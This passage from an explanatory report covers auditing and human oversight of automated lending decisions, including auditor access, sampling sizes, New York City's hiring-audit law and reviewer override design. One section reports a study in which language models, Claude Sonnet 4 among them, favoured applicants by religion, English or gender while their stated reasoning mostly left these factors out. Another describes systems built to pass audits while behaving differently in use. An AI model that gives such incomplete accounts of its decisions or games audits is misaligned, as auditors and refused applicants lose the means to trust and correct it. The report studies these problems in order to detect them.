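The lender could partly answer this argument by fixing its method, settings and reference group in advance and depositing a hash of them with an outsider, so that it can't choose the most convenient explanation for each applicant. It could still choose a convenient method at the start, so a regulator might prefer to set the method itself. Counterfactuals would also help, because they are easier to check than estimates of importance. The claim "With an income of €1,900, the model would have estimated 4.9%" is either true or false, and an auditor can find out which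 by running the model. But the lender can choose which counterfactuals to mention.

### Allowing models that are hard to explain

Financial regulators must decide how to treat models that predict well but are hard to explain. In *Managing explanations*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) cite Bordt and colleagues and agree that current explanation methods can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. They do not, however, conclude that regulators should ban complex models.

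Pérez-Cruz and colleagues instead suggest stricter explanation requirements for riskier uses, and several explanation methods for a complex model, since one may not be informative enough. A regulator could require a bank to justify choosing a complex model by showing how much better it performs than a simple one in varied conditions. If the complex model is clearly and significantly better but falls slightly short of the standard for explanations, the regulator could allow it with safeguards. These include frequent tests, some by third parties, of whether the results repeat, along with monitoring, better control of data and human oversight. For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest limiting the model to certain types of risk, or setting a floor below which its results cannot reduce the requirement.

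The case for exemptions is stronger for internal forecasting than for credit refusals. If a bank uses a complex model to predict its total losses, the bank and its supervisor both want the prediction to be accurate, and they can compare it with the actual losses. A refused applicant gains little from the model's average accuracy if her own data is wrong. Monitoring may not help her either, because the lender never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid.

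### A language model's stated reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but this does not reliably solve the problem. The text, known as a chain of thought, is itself an output of the model and can leave out things that affected the decision. An auditor might read that the model refused the applicant because her debts were high relative to her income, when something the text omits also affected the decision.

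In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on loan, hiring and university admissions decisions. Their software produced pairs of applications that differed in one detail, such as the applicant's religion, then checked whether the decision changed and whether the model cited that detail as a reason. They counted a detail as unmentioned if the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

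On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority religions. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision differed between the two. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable for one applicant and acceptable for the other. Gemma 3 27B favoured applications that suggested good English by 4.8 percentage points and those written in a formal tone by 4.4 points, also mostly without mentioning these factors.

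Models left biases unmentioned even when their reasoning was longer or more open about applicants' backgrounds. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned those backgrounds far more often than the other models, sometimes to call them irrelevant, but it still approved women about two percentage points more often without citing gender. A model trained specifically to reason had as many unmentioned biases in the loan test as a similar model without that training.

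The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Changing one detail can accidentally change others, although the researchers removed 42% of the proposed details to reduce this risk. The method also misses some biases. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply secret preferences, their software found 85% of them.

An auditor should therefore treat stated reasoning as a lead. If it mentions an income of €1,100, she can check that figure against the bank payments. If it mentions the applicant's religion, she has a reason to investigate. If it doesn't, she has learned very little, and should test pairs of applications before concluding that religion played no part. For the same reason, the lender should not copy the model's stated reasons into a refusal notice until it has tested whether changing those factors changes the result.

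### Simpler models

The lender could avoid much of this by using a model that people can follow. A short decision tree sorts applicants with a few yes-or-no questions. A generalised additive model calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, much like the points system above. The lender can then read the contributions directly instead of estimating them afterwards.

Simple types of model can become hard to understand as they grow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so a decision tree with hundreds of branches may be no easier to understand than a complex model.

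The evidence is mixed on the usual objection to simple models, that they predict less accurately. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues generally expect complex models to perform better, but cite a report by Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute which found that complex models do not always do so. They also mention a 2025 proposal to restrict a credit model's internal logic during training, intended to improve both its predictions and its clarity.

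A lender can measure the difference on its own past loans without settling the general question. Suppose that, with the same number of approvals, 32 of every 1,000 borrowers default under the simple model and 30 under the complex one. If the lender loses half of an €8,000 loan in each default, the simple model costs an extra €8 per loan. The lender can compare this with the cost of explanation software, additional testing and disputes. A difference of €200 per loan would be a much stronger argument for the complex model.

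A simple model may not work well enough for some tasks, such as reading bank statements. The lender could still use complex software only to extract facts that a person can check, and leave the credit decision to a simple model. Before deciding, the lender could ask the applicant, "Is your monthly income €1,100?" She would probably have noticed the missing wage at once.

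## Letting auditors in and rehearsing an audit

If the lender never asks the applicant to confirm her income, it may take an auditor to find the missing wage. Whether the auditor can find it depends on what the lender lets the auditor see and do. Regulators can demand many kinds of evidence by law, but an auditor hired by the lender gets only what the contract allows. The lender should therefore plan the auditor's access while designing the system.

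### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What it could reveal at the lender | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The 6% limit, who approved it and how the lender tested the model | Whether the running system matches the documents |
| Queries to the system | How the outcome changes with income or debts | Past decisions, and faults that no test case triggers |
| Decision records | The €800 payment that the software left unclassified | Applications that never produced a record |
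| Model internals | A sudden jump in estimated risk at a particular income | Errors in the data that reached the model |
| Staff interviews | Workarounds, ignored alerts and unwritten reasons | Anything staff do not know or will not say |

In early 2024, outside auditors of the most advanced AI models relied mainly on choosing inputs and studying the outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this "black-box" access is too limited. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, since even twenty yes-or-no questions can be answered in more than a million ways. Her results therefore depend on her guesses about which inputs matter.

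Queries also make it hard to examine the parts of a system separately. If the auditor submits a test application with two wages and the lender wrongly refuses it, she can't tell whether the income software, the model or the rules caused the refusal. But if she can query only the model, she has to type in the income herself, so she will miss the fault in the income software. She needs to be able to enter test data at each step of the decision chain.

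Casper and colleagues recommend two further kinds of access. "White-box" access lets the auditor inspect the model's internal values and retrain it to look for hidden behaviour. "Outside-the-box" access covers documentation, source code, training data and the developer's test results, so that the auditor can trace a problem to a data set or a design choice. Most of their examples concern large generative models, which are much harder to explore through queries than a credit model with thirty inputs.

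*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends queries as the minimum access any auditor should have, because they give concrete evidence about the particular system and work with any model. This is compatible with thinking that queries are not enough. For the refused applicant, the decision records matter most, since neither the documents nor the model's internals contain her second wage. Casper and colleagues also want audit reports to state what access the auditor had. A finding of no bias is much weaker evidence after 200 queries than after a full examination of the records and training data.

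Interviews can uncover problems that staff have learned to work around. A reviewer might mention that she always telephones applicants whose income looks too low, which would suggest that the income software has a known fault. But managers can distort what auditors hear. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of monitoring by the accounting firm PwC, which missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. The auditor should choose whom to interview and speak to them without their managers present.

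### An interface for the auditor

The auditor needs her own read-only account, which covers every relevant record and expires when the audit ends. She should be able to search by decision number and by features such as date, outcome, rule version or unclassified regular payments.

She also needs to export the results in a common machine-readable format, such as CSV or JSON, with a description of every field. Poor formats waste a lot of time. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding 44 published audit reports on hiring software and extracting their figures. Most of the tables were not machine-readable, and the reports often omitted the software's version number.

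The lender can give the auditor a test environment for queries, which can be the separate copy of the system that the lender uses to replay past decisions.

The lender should log which files the auditor opens and exports, because she is reading strangers' bank payments. The log also protects her if someone accuses her of leaking data. It reveals which files she has chosen, so the lender's data protection officer could hold it and keep it from the credit team until she has finished.

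By default, the files can show decision numbers instead of names, and the auditor can request a name when she needs to contact someone. To protect the model, the lender can let her run any analysis on it but prevent her from copying its internal values. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. A confidentiality agreement can cover the data and the model, but it should not let the lender suppress her findings. Raji and colleagues criticise the hiring-software company HireVue for controlling the scope of an audit it had commissioned, handling all publicity about the results and requiring people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report.

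### How many files to check

An auditor can't read 3.65 million files a year, but a fairly small random sample can support a strong conclusion. If *p* is the share of decisions that are wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose the auditor wants to show that the error rate is below 1%. If it were exactly 1%, she would find no errors in *n* files with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. She chooses *n* so that this probability is at most 5%:

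0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

She therefore needs 299 files. If none contains an error, she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, meaning that a rate of 1% or more would produce an error-free sample at most one time in twenty. The number of files she needs hardly depends on how many decisions the lender makes. At 30 minutes a file, the work takes about 150 hours, or 19 working days.

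If the auditor finds one error in 299 files, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.6%. A plan that tolerates one error needs 473 files from the start. For a stricter target, such as showing that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor needs 2,995 files with no errors.

To catch errors like the one in the refused applicant's file, the auditor has to compare each recorded income with the bank payments, not just replay the decision.

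**Small groups.** If 5% of applicants have two jobs, a sample of 299 will contain about 15 of them. If all 15 files are clean, the auditor can conclude only that the error rate in this group is below about 18%. If the lender got 18% of these applicants wrong and everyone else right, its overall error rate would be 0.9%, which meets the 1% target. To show that the error rate among people with two jobs is below 1%, the auditor needs another 299 files from that group. Searching the lender's data for "two jobs" would miss the people the software misread, because it recorded only one job for them. She should search for regular payments from at least two payers instead.

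Testing many groups increases the risk of false reassurance. If ten groups each had an error rate of exactly 1%, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%. Deng (2026) handles a similar problem in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* by dividing the permitted risk among all the tests. With ten groups, the permitted risk for each group would be 0.5% instead of 5%, and the auditor would need 528 clean files per group.

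The auditor should draw the sample, because the calculation works only if every decision has the same chance of selection. If the lender chooses the files and leaves out those with complaints, 299 clean files are no evidence of how it treated the people who complained. The lender should first deposit a hash of the complete list of decision numbers with an outsider, and the auditor should then pick from the list at random. She can check that nothing is missing by comparing the list with a count the lender does not control. If the list has 9,940 decisions for a day when the credit agency received 10,000 enquiries from the lender, she should ask about the other 60.

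### Passing an audit but behaving differently in use

Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know an auditor's tests can change the model's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying fault. The lender could connect the test environment to a more lenient model, or program the system to recognise the auditor's account. It could also mislead her without intending to, for example by putting its best reviewers on duty during the audit. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 hospitals in England in which patients rated the wards cleaner during inspection periods.

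Several checks make this harder:

- **Comparison with production records.** The auditor picks 299 recent decisions and runs them through the test environment. If every estimate and outcome matches, fewer than 1% of decisions are likely to differ between the two systems.
- **Unannounced tests.** Volunteers apply through the ordinary form on dates that the lender does not know. They must be real people, since the credit agency would have no file on an invented one, and the enquiries may affect their credit records.
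- **Independent data.** The auditor obtains bank statements directly from some past applicants and compares them with the income that the lender recorded.

The comparison fails if the lender has falsified its production records. A few dozen volunteers are too few to measure an error rate of 1%, and people who agree to share their bank statements may not be typical applicants. Announced visits are still useful. Research on nursing homes cited by Raji and colleagues found that unannounced inspections gave better information about quality of care, but that announced ones may be better for finding organisational problems.

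Auditors' incentives also affect what they report. In a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the audited firm did. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditing firms were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Raji and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay. The evidence for forcing companies to change auditors regularly is more mixed, because a new auditor has to learn the system from scratch.

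### New York City's hiring law

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using such software unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and notify applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

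The audits compare how often the software selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply.

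The law applies only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same product, yet only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of work.

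Nobody could tell how many of the other 373 employers had broken the law. Some may not have used the software, some may have decided the law did not cover them, and others may have had an audit but chosen not to publish it. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. At $1,500 a day, a year without a report could cost $547,500, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also said that many, if not most, tools on the market had ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were that low.

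Gerchick and colleagues later analysed a larger collection of 116 audits, all they could find up to November 2024, and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier figure because one audit contains many ratios. But they also found that many audits revealed little about how the software treated real applicants. In some, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Others pooled data from several employers, and readers often could not tell whether any of it came from the employer that had posted the report. Some employers or auditors overwrote the first year's report by posting the second at the same web address.

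Most audits also lacked data on some applicants' sex or race. Suppose that, in the example above, another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women whom the software rejected, the selection rate for women would be 40/120, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If the software had selected all 20, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated these lower and upper limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the applicants with missing data resembled the others, 28% were below 0.8.

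In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP relied on complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. DCWP reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP also did not follow its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

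DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the software where appropriate. By November 2026 it had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The city has a similar weakness in its own use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) explains that the city relies on its agencies to report which tools they have.

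Two features of the law explain much of this. Because employers decide whether the law applies to them, a missing report is not evidence that an employer broke it. Because the law places duties on employers but not on the vendors that run most of the software, neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the data and systems that an audit needs. To avoid the first problem, the lender can have someone outside the credit team decide which systems an audit covers and record the reasons, along with evidence such as how often reviewers depart from the score. To avoid the second, it can write the auditor's access into its contracts with vendors.

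### How evidence decays

Even if a lender gives auditors full access, its records may have become less useful over time. Solozobov lists six kinds of decay, drawing on safety research into how working practice drifts from written procedure. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of decay | Example at the lender | How someone could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Content staleness: recorded inputs no longer match the real ones | The software records income from an old customer profile, not the figure sent to the model | A replay gives a different estimate |
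| Schema drift: recorded logic no longer matches the live logic | The lender adds a rule for self-employed people, but the record has no field for it | The recorded rules do not lead to the recorded outcome |
| Coverage erosion: new connections escape the records | Applications from a new price-comparison website arrive without case numbers | The website sent more applications than the lender can find |
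| Metric erosion: quality measures lapse under pressure | Staff stop recalibrating the model but keep updating the date | No test report supports the date |
| Override accumulation: corrections become routine | Reviewers fix missed wages so often that nobody reports them | A count of overrides by reason shows the pattern |
| Ground truth delay: outcomes arrive too late | The lender learns who defaulted a year later, after replacing the model | Staff cannot link repayments to the old model |

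None of these requires anyone to alter a stored record, so a hash chain would show nothing wrong. Solozobov does not estimate how quickly each kind of decay sets in, but the lender can find out by rehearsing an audit regularly.

### A rehearsal

1. Someone outside the credit team picks 20 past decisions. Ten are random. The other ten are difficult, such as the oldest decision still in the archive, one by a retired model, one that a reviewer reversed and one from the day of a system failure.
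2. An employee who did not build the system receives the decision numbers and an auditor's account, but no other help.
3. The employee reconstructs each decision from the form to the notice, answers the lender's ten audit questions and notes how long each answer took.
4. The employee counts the missing links, for example between an income figure and the payments behind it, or between a rule and its approval.
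5. Engineers fix the cause of each gap. They do not fill in the old files, which would hide the problem.
6. Three months later, a different employee repeats the exercise with 20 new decisions.

Suppose each of 20 decisions should have eight links, 160 in total, and 19 are missing. If 14 of those belong to applications from the price-comparison website, the engineers know where to start. The time taken to produce each answer is just as useful. If most answers take ten minutes but one takes three days because only one engineer can open the archive of retired models, the lender will miss its one-hour target whenever that engineer is on holiday.

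The organiser can also alter one payment and delete one decision in a copy of the records to see whether the employee notices. A rehearsal is a good way to find faults, but it cannot show that there are none. Even if all ten randomly chosen decisions are complete, up to 26% of the lender's records could still have gaps.

Companies can also rehearse an audit by checking what an outsider would see. In New York, an employer could have asked someone to find its audit report on its website within 30 minutes. The Comptroller's test calls checked the city's hotline in the same way, and DCWP could have made such calls itself at almost no cost.

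### Audits and reviews compete for the same people

Rehearsals and file checks need experienced staff, often the same people who review difficult cases. Deng studied these competing demands on staff in fraud detection, where software approves low-risk transactions, blocks high-risk ones and sends the rest to analysts. In Deng's scheme, the software may act alone only while random audits of its decisions provide enough evidence that errors are rare. Each audit adds evidence but takes time an analyst could spend reviewing the transactions the software sends on.

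Deng simulated the scheme on past transactions. For one set of online payments, with audit results arriving after three days, the total share of transactions that people had to examine changed as follows:

| Automatic decisions audited | Transactions examined by people, including audits |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

With too few audits, the evidence was too weak for the software to decide as many transactions, so more went to analysts, while too many audits took up the analysts' time. The best audit rate differed between data sets. For a set of card payments, people examined 46% of transactions on average, but in at least one period in twenty they had to examine all of them. Deng counted reviews without modelling how long each took or how queues built up, so these figures could understate the difficulty for a real team.

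Audit results also lose value with age. Deng proves that past audits cannot guarantee today's error rate unless someone assumes a limit on how fast it can change. Suppose the lender's maximum is 1%, and the rate could have risen by half a percentage point since the audited decisions. The auditor then has to use the old sample to show that the rate was below 0.5%, which takes 598 clean files instead of 299. If the rate could have risen by a full point, no number of old files is enough.

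Checking 299 automatic decisions every quarter would add about five files per working day to the 500 that the lender's reviewers already handle. Auditing 5% of its automatic decisions, the lowest rate in Deng's table, would add 475 a day and require about 30 more reviewers. A modest random sample, with extra files from groups such as people with two jobs, is therefore more realistic. The lender should reserve staff hours for it, or managers will be tempted to cancel the checks whenever the queue of applicants grows.

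## Letting people override single decisions

If an auditor finds the missing wage, someone at the lender still has to change the decision, because the auditor cannot approve the loan. The system's designers decide in advance when that person sees the case and what actions they can take.

### Before the decision, shortly after it, or on appeal

With approval before effect, the software prepares a decision that takes effect only after a person confirms it. The lender already handles its 500 middling applications this way. With a window for reversal, the software's decision takes effect at once but stays easy to undo for a fixed period. With review on appeal, the decision stands unless the applicant contests it.

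Suppose the lender's rules refuse 2,000 people a day, and the lender wants a person to approve each refusal. At six minutes a file, the reviews would take 200 hours a day. The lender would need about 27 full-time reviewers, each spending seven and a half hours a day on files, in addition to the 31 or so who handle the middling applications at 30 minutes a file.

| Design | Extra reviewers | Delay | Where it fits |
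|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before effect | About 27 at six minutes a file | Hours or more for everyone refused | Serious harm that is hard to undo, such as seizing a tax refund |
| Window for reversal | Depends on how many people object | None for the notice, but the effect waits, for example 14 days | Decisions that can wait, such as stopping a benefit |
| Review on appeal | Six or seven if 5% of those refused appeal and each file takes 30 minutes | None at first, then days or weeks for people wrongly refused | Smaller harm that the person can recognise and the lender can repair |

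During a 14-day window for objections, a benefits agency would keep paying. A lender would keep the application open, so that an applicant could correct an income figure and get a new decision without filling in a new form. The window works only if an objection suspends the decision's effect. In Michigan, Grant Bauserman protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund.

Reviewers could also check a random sample of refusals. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the authority that supervises data protection in the EU's institutions, warns that sampling usually finds errors after the harm is done, and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed. Checking the sample while the window is open would catch more errors before they cause harm, but would still miss those outside the sample.

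### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person overseeing a system is effective only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power.** The person can change the outcome. A button that the rest of the system ignores does not count.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the case, the system and the likely effects of stepping in.
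- **Self-control.** The person can pay attention and act on their own judgement. A job so dull that anyone's mind would wander fails this condition.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, and has no stronger reason to let it pass.

Sterz and colleagues argued for these conditions from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, but did not test them in an experiment. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so a reviewer of email sorting need not meet each condition as fully as a reviewer of loan refusals.

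To meet these conditions, the lender's reviewers need to see the bank payments as well as the €1,100 figure, and have time to read them. They need to know that the income software sometimes misses a second wage. They also need authority to change a refusal without asking a manager or being penalised for it. Article 14 of the AI Act and California's test for human involvement cover information and authority, but neither sets a minimum review time.

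Organizations can penalize overrides unintentionally. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report after every override may let a bad decision stand because they doubt they can justify changing it. Combining two jobs can have a similar effect, since a reviewer whose bonus depends on few customers defaulting has a reason to leave doubtful refusals alone. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on job design research to argue that motivating work makes reviewers more likely to have fitting intentions, though it cannot prevent someone with ill intent from reviewing badly.

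Polish job centres lacked several of these things. From 2014, they used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups based on 24 pieces of data about each. The group determined what help someone could apply for, and the third group, about 30% of the unemployed, got little in practice. Clerks could refuse the computer's result, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicate that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Mostly they had no time to consider the result in detail, and they also feared repercussions if someone later questioned the decision. EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, and that clerks lacked training and clear guidelines.

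*Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that many clerks treated the software's result as final, while others used it as one part of a wider assessment. Some adjusted the group to suit what the unemployed person expected. If they did this by choosing different answers during the interview, the statistics would not have counted the change as an override. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because parliament had not set the scope of the data in law, and the government decided to abolish it by December 2019.

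### How often people catch errors

Governments have relied on human review without much evidence that it works. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that a person keep discretion, and others called for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. He compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require.

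People make mistakes both when they accept an algorithm's output and when they override it. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges regularly departed from risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the software recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green also cites research in which training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

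Wrong suggestions can also mislead experts. EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for invented patients were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easily understood explanation. A lender that adds a short explanation to each score may therefore make its reviewers more confident in wrong scores.

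The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment closer to the lender's work. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. As job applicants, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. As borrowers, they received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict who would perform well, a "generic" kind that used gender and nationality and a "fair" kind that left them out.

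Next, 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, about a third had recommendations from the fair model, and the rest had recommendations from the generic one. The researchers told those with AI whether their model might discriminate, and paid all participants according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

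The professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when the overall grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and those with the AI earned no more than those without it. They were also no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one.

Both models still affected the results. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model they favoured men. The fair model did not reduce bias based on nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A model's bias can apparently influence reviewers even when they disregard much of its useful advice. The Commission's summary of the study (EU Policy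 Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

The experiment involved a few euros and a test of addition, so the percentages may not carry over to real lending. Its participants also saw only information that the model had already used, while a reviewer who can see the applicant's bank payments can add information that the model did not use.

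### Giving people a question they can answer

Some reviewers do catch errors. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff were able to override many of the algorithm's mistakes. In a case study of lending, HIIG considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases.

Sterz and colleagues describe one way to find the ambiguous cases. The software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the software acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate than people who could choose any answer.

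The lender's income software could do this for payments. It might label the €800 as "wages or family transfer" and send that question to a person, who would see that the payer is a cleaning company and answer within a minute. This is a much better use of a reviewer than asking whether 6.8% seems too high. The lender would still need random checks to catch payments that the software put in the wrong category with high confidence.

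Reviewers who see the score first tend to judge closer to it and pay more attention to facts that support it. The lender can instead show the application and bank payments first, ask for a provisional decision, and only then reveal the score. Green considers this promising, although Sterz and colleagues note that people like systems less when they have to think before seeing the answer. It also takes longer, which makes it hard to fit into six minutes.

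### Why the override rate says little

Suppose that 100 of the day's 2,000 refusals are wrong, and that reviewers change 20 refusals to approvals, 15 of them correctly. They have overridden 1% of the refusals, and three-quarters of their overrides are correct, but they have caught only 15% of the errors. The other 85 people are still wrongly refused, and the five mistaken approvals are new errors, so the total number of errors falls from 100 to 90.

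Other teams could have the same override rate and very different results:

| Team | Wrong refusals | Overrides | Correct overrides | Errors caught | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 (1%) | 15 | 15% | 90 |
| B | 100 | 20 (1%) | 2 | 2% | 116 |
| C | 20 | 20 (1%) | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| D | 100 | 200 (10%) | 60 | 60% | 180 |

Team B does more harm than good, and team C is perfect. Team D catches most of the errors but adds 140 of its own. The Polish clerks' rate of just under 1% would fit any of the first three teams, so the clerks' lack of time and fear of supervisors are stronger evidence against that system. The same caution applies to VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An outside audit found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether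 officers were using their own judgement.

Some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the software too often. Green disagrees, arguing that frequent overrides do not fix a bad algorithm because people tend to override the wrong decisions. If software needs many corrections, its owner should improve it or stop using it. A target such as "override at least 5%" would also encourage the lender's reviewers to change decisions at random towards the end of the month to meet it.

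To calculate the share of errors caught, the lender has to find the ones its reviewers missed. Experienced staff could spend 30 minutes on each of the 20 overrides and on each of 300 refusals chosen at random from the 1,980 that reviewers confirmed. If 15 of the overrides were correct and 13 of the 300 refusals were wrong, reviewers caught 15 errors and missed an estimated 86 (1,980 × 13/300), out of a total of about 101. With a sample of this size, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 9% to 23%. The check takes 160 hours, so the lender might do it once a quarter.

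### Planted test cases

X-ray security screening uses a quicker measure called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted each one. The EDPS recommends such techniques because people become less vigilant when a system rarely makes obvious mistakes.

The lender could take an old application with a known correct outcome, remove one wage from the income figure and put the file into the ordinary queue. Giving each of 27 reviewers one test file a day would take 2.7 hours of work a day across the group and produce 540 results in 20 working days. That is enough to compare how often reviewers catch different kinds of error, such as a missing wage or a debt that belongs to someone else. Each reviewer would have only 20 results, which is too few to rank individuals, because someone who catches 15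 of 20 could have a true rate of anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

Some test files should contain correct refusals, because otherwise a reviewer who overrode everything would get a perfect score. Reviewers should know that the lender plants test files, but not which ones they are. The software must keep these files out of the lender's statistics and prevent them from triggering notices or credit enquiries.

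Tests can also overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors but only 15% of real ones, the planted errors are probably too easy to spot, or the reviewers' screen doesn't show the real ones. In the second case, more training would achieve little until the lender changed the screen.

Planted cases become more useful as the software improves, because reviewers who rarely see a real error may stop looking for one. At six minutes a file, a reviewer handles about 75 refusals a day. The reviewer will see three or four errors a day if 5% of refusals are wrong, but only one about every 13 working days if one in a thousand is wrong.

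### Approval by severity and reversibility

Reviewers would have more time for each file if fewer files needed review. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, propose three tiers of approval for AI agents that work in banks' security teams. An agent may take reversible actions by itself, such as looking up a suspicious address. An analyst must countersign actions with a moderate effect. If an action is severe, is hard to reverse or affects customers, a named person must explicitly approve it and record a justification. In their example, an agent flags an email requesting €184,000 as a possible impersonation. It rates the severity as medium and its confidence as 0.71, so the work stops until an analyst signs. They have not yet tested the design.

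The lender's version might look like this:

| Tier | Examples | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asking for a missing document; refusing a loan when all the records agree | None beforehand, but the applicant has a 14-day window and a right to human review |
| 2 | Refusing someone whose account shows an unclassified regular payment | One reviewer |
| 3 | Reporting suspected fraud to a database that other banks use; demanding early repayment | Two people who decide separately, one of them a named manager, with written reasons |

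The refused applicant would fall into the second tier because of the €800 payment.

In the design by Fatouros and colleagues, the main agent chooses the tier. An agent that has misunderstood a case may also misjudge whether the case needs approval, so the lender should assign each case a tier using fixed rules outside the agent. Low confidence is a good reason to move a case up a tier, but high confidence should not move one down, as with the evidence tiers.

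The two people in the third tier should each decide before seeing the other's decision, because the first opinion may influence the second. EDPS calls this the parallel form of the four-eyes principle. It costs twice as much as one review and may catch fewer errors than managers expect. If each reviewer catches 15% of errors and their misses are unrelated, the pair catches about 28% (1 − 0.85²). In practice, two people with the same screen and the same six minutes will often miss the same errors, so the pair will probably catch less than that.

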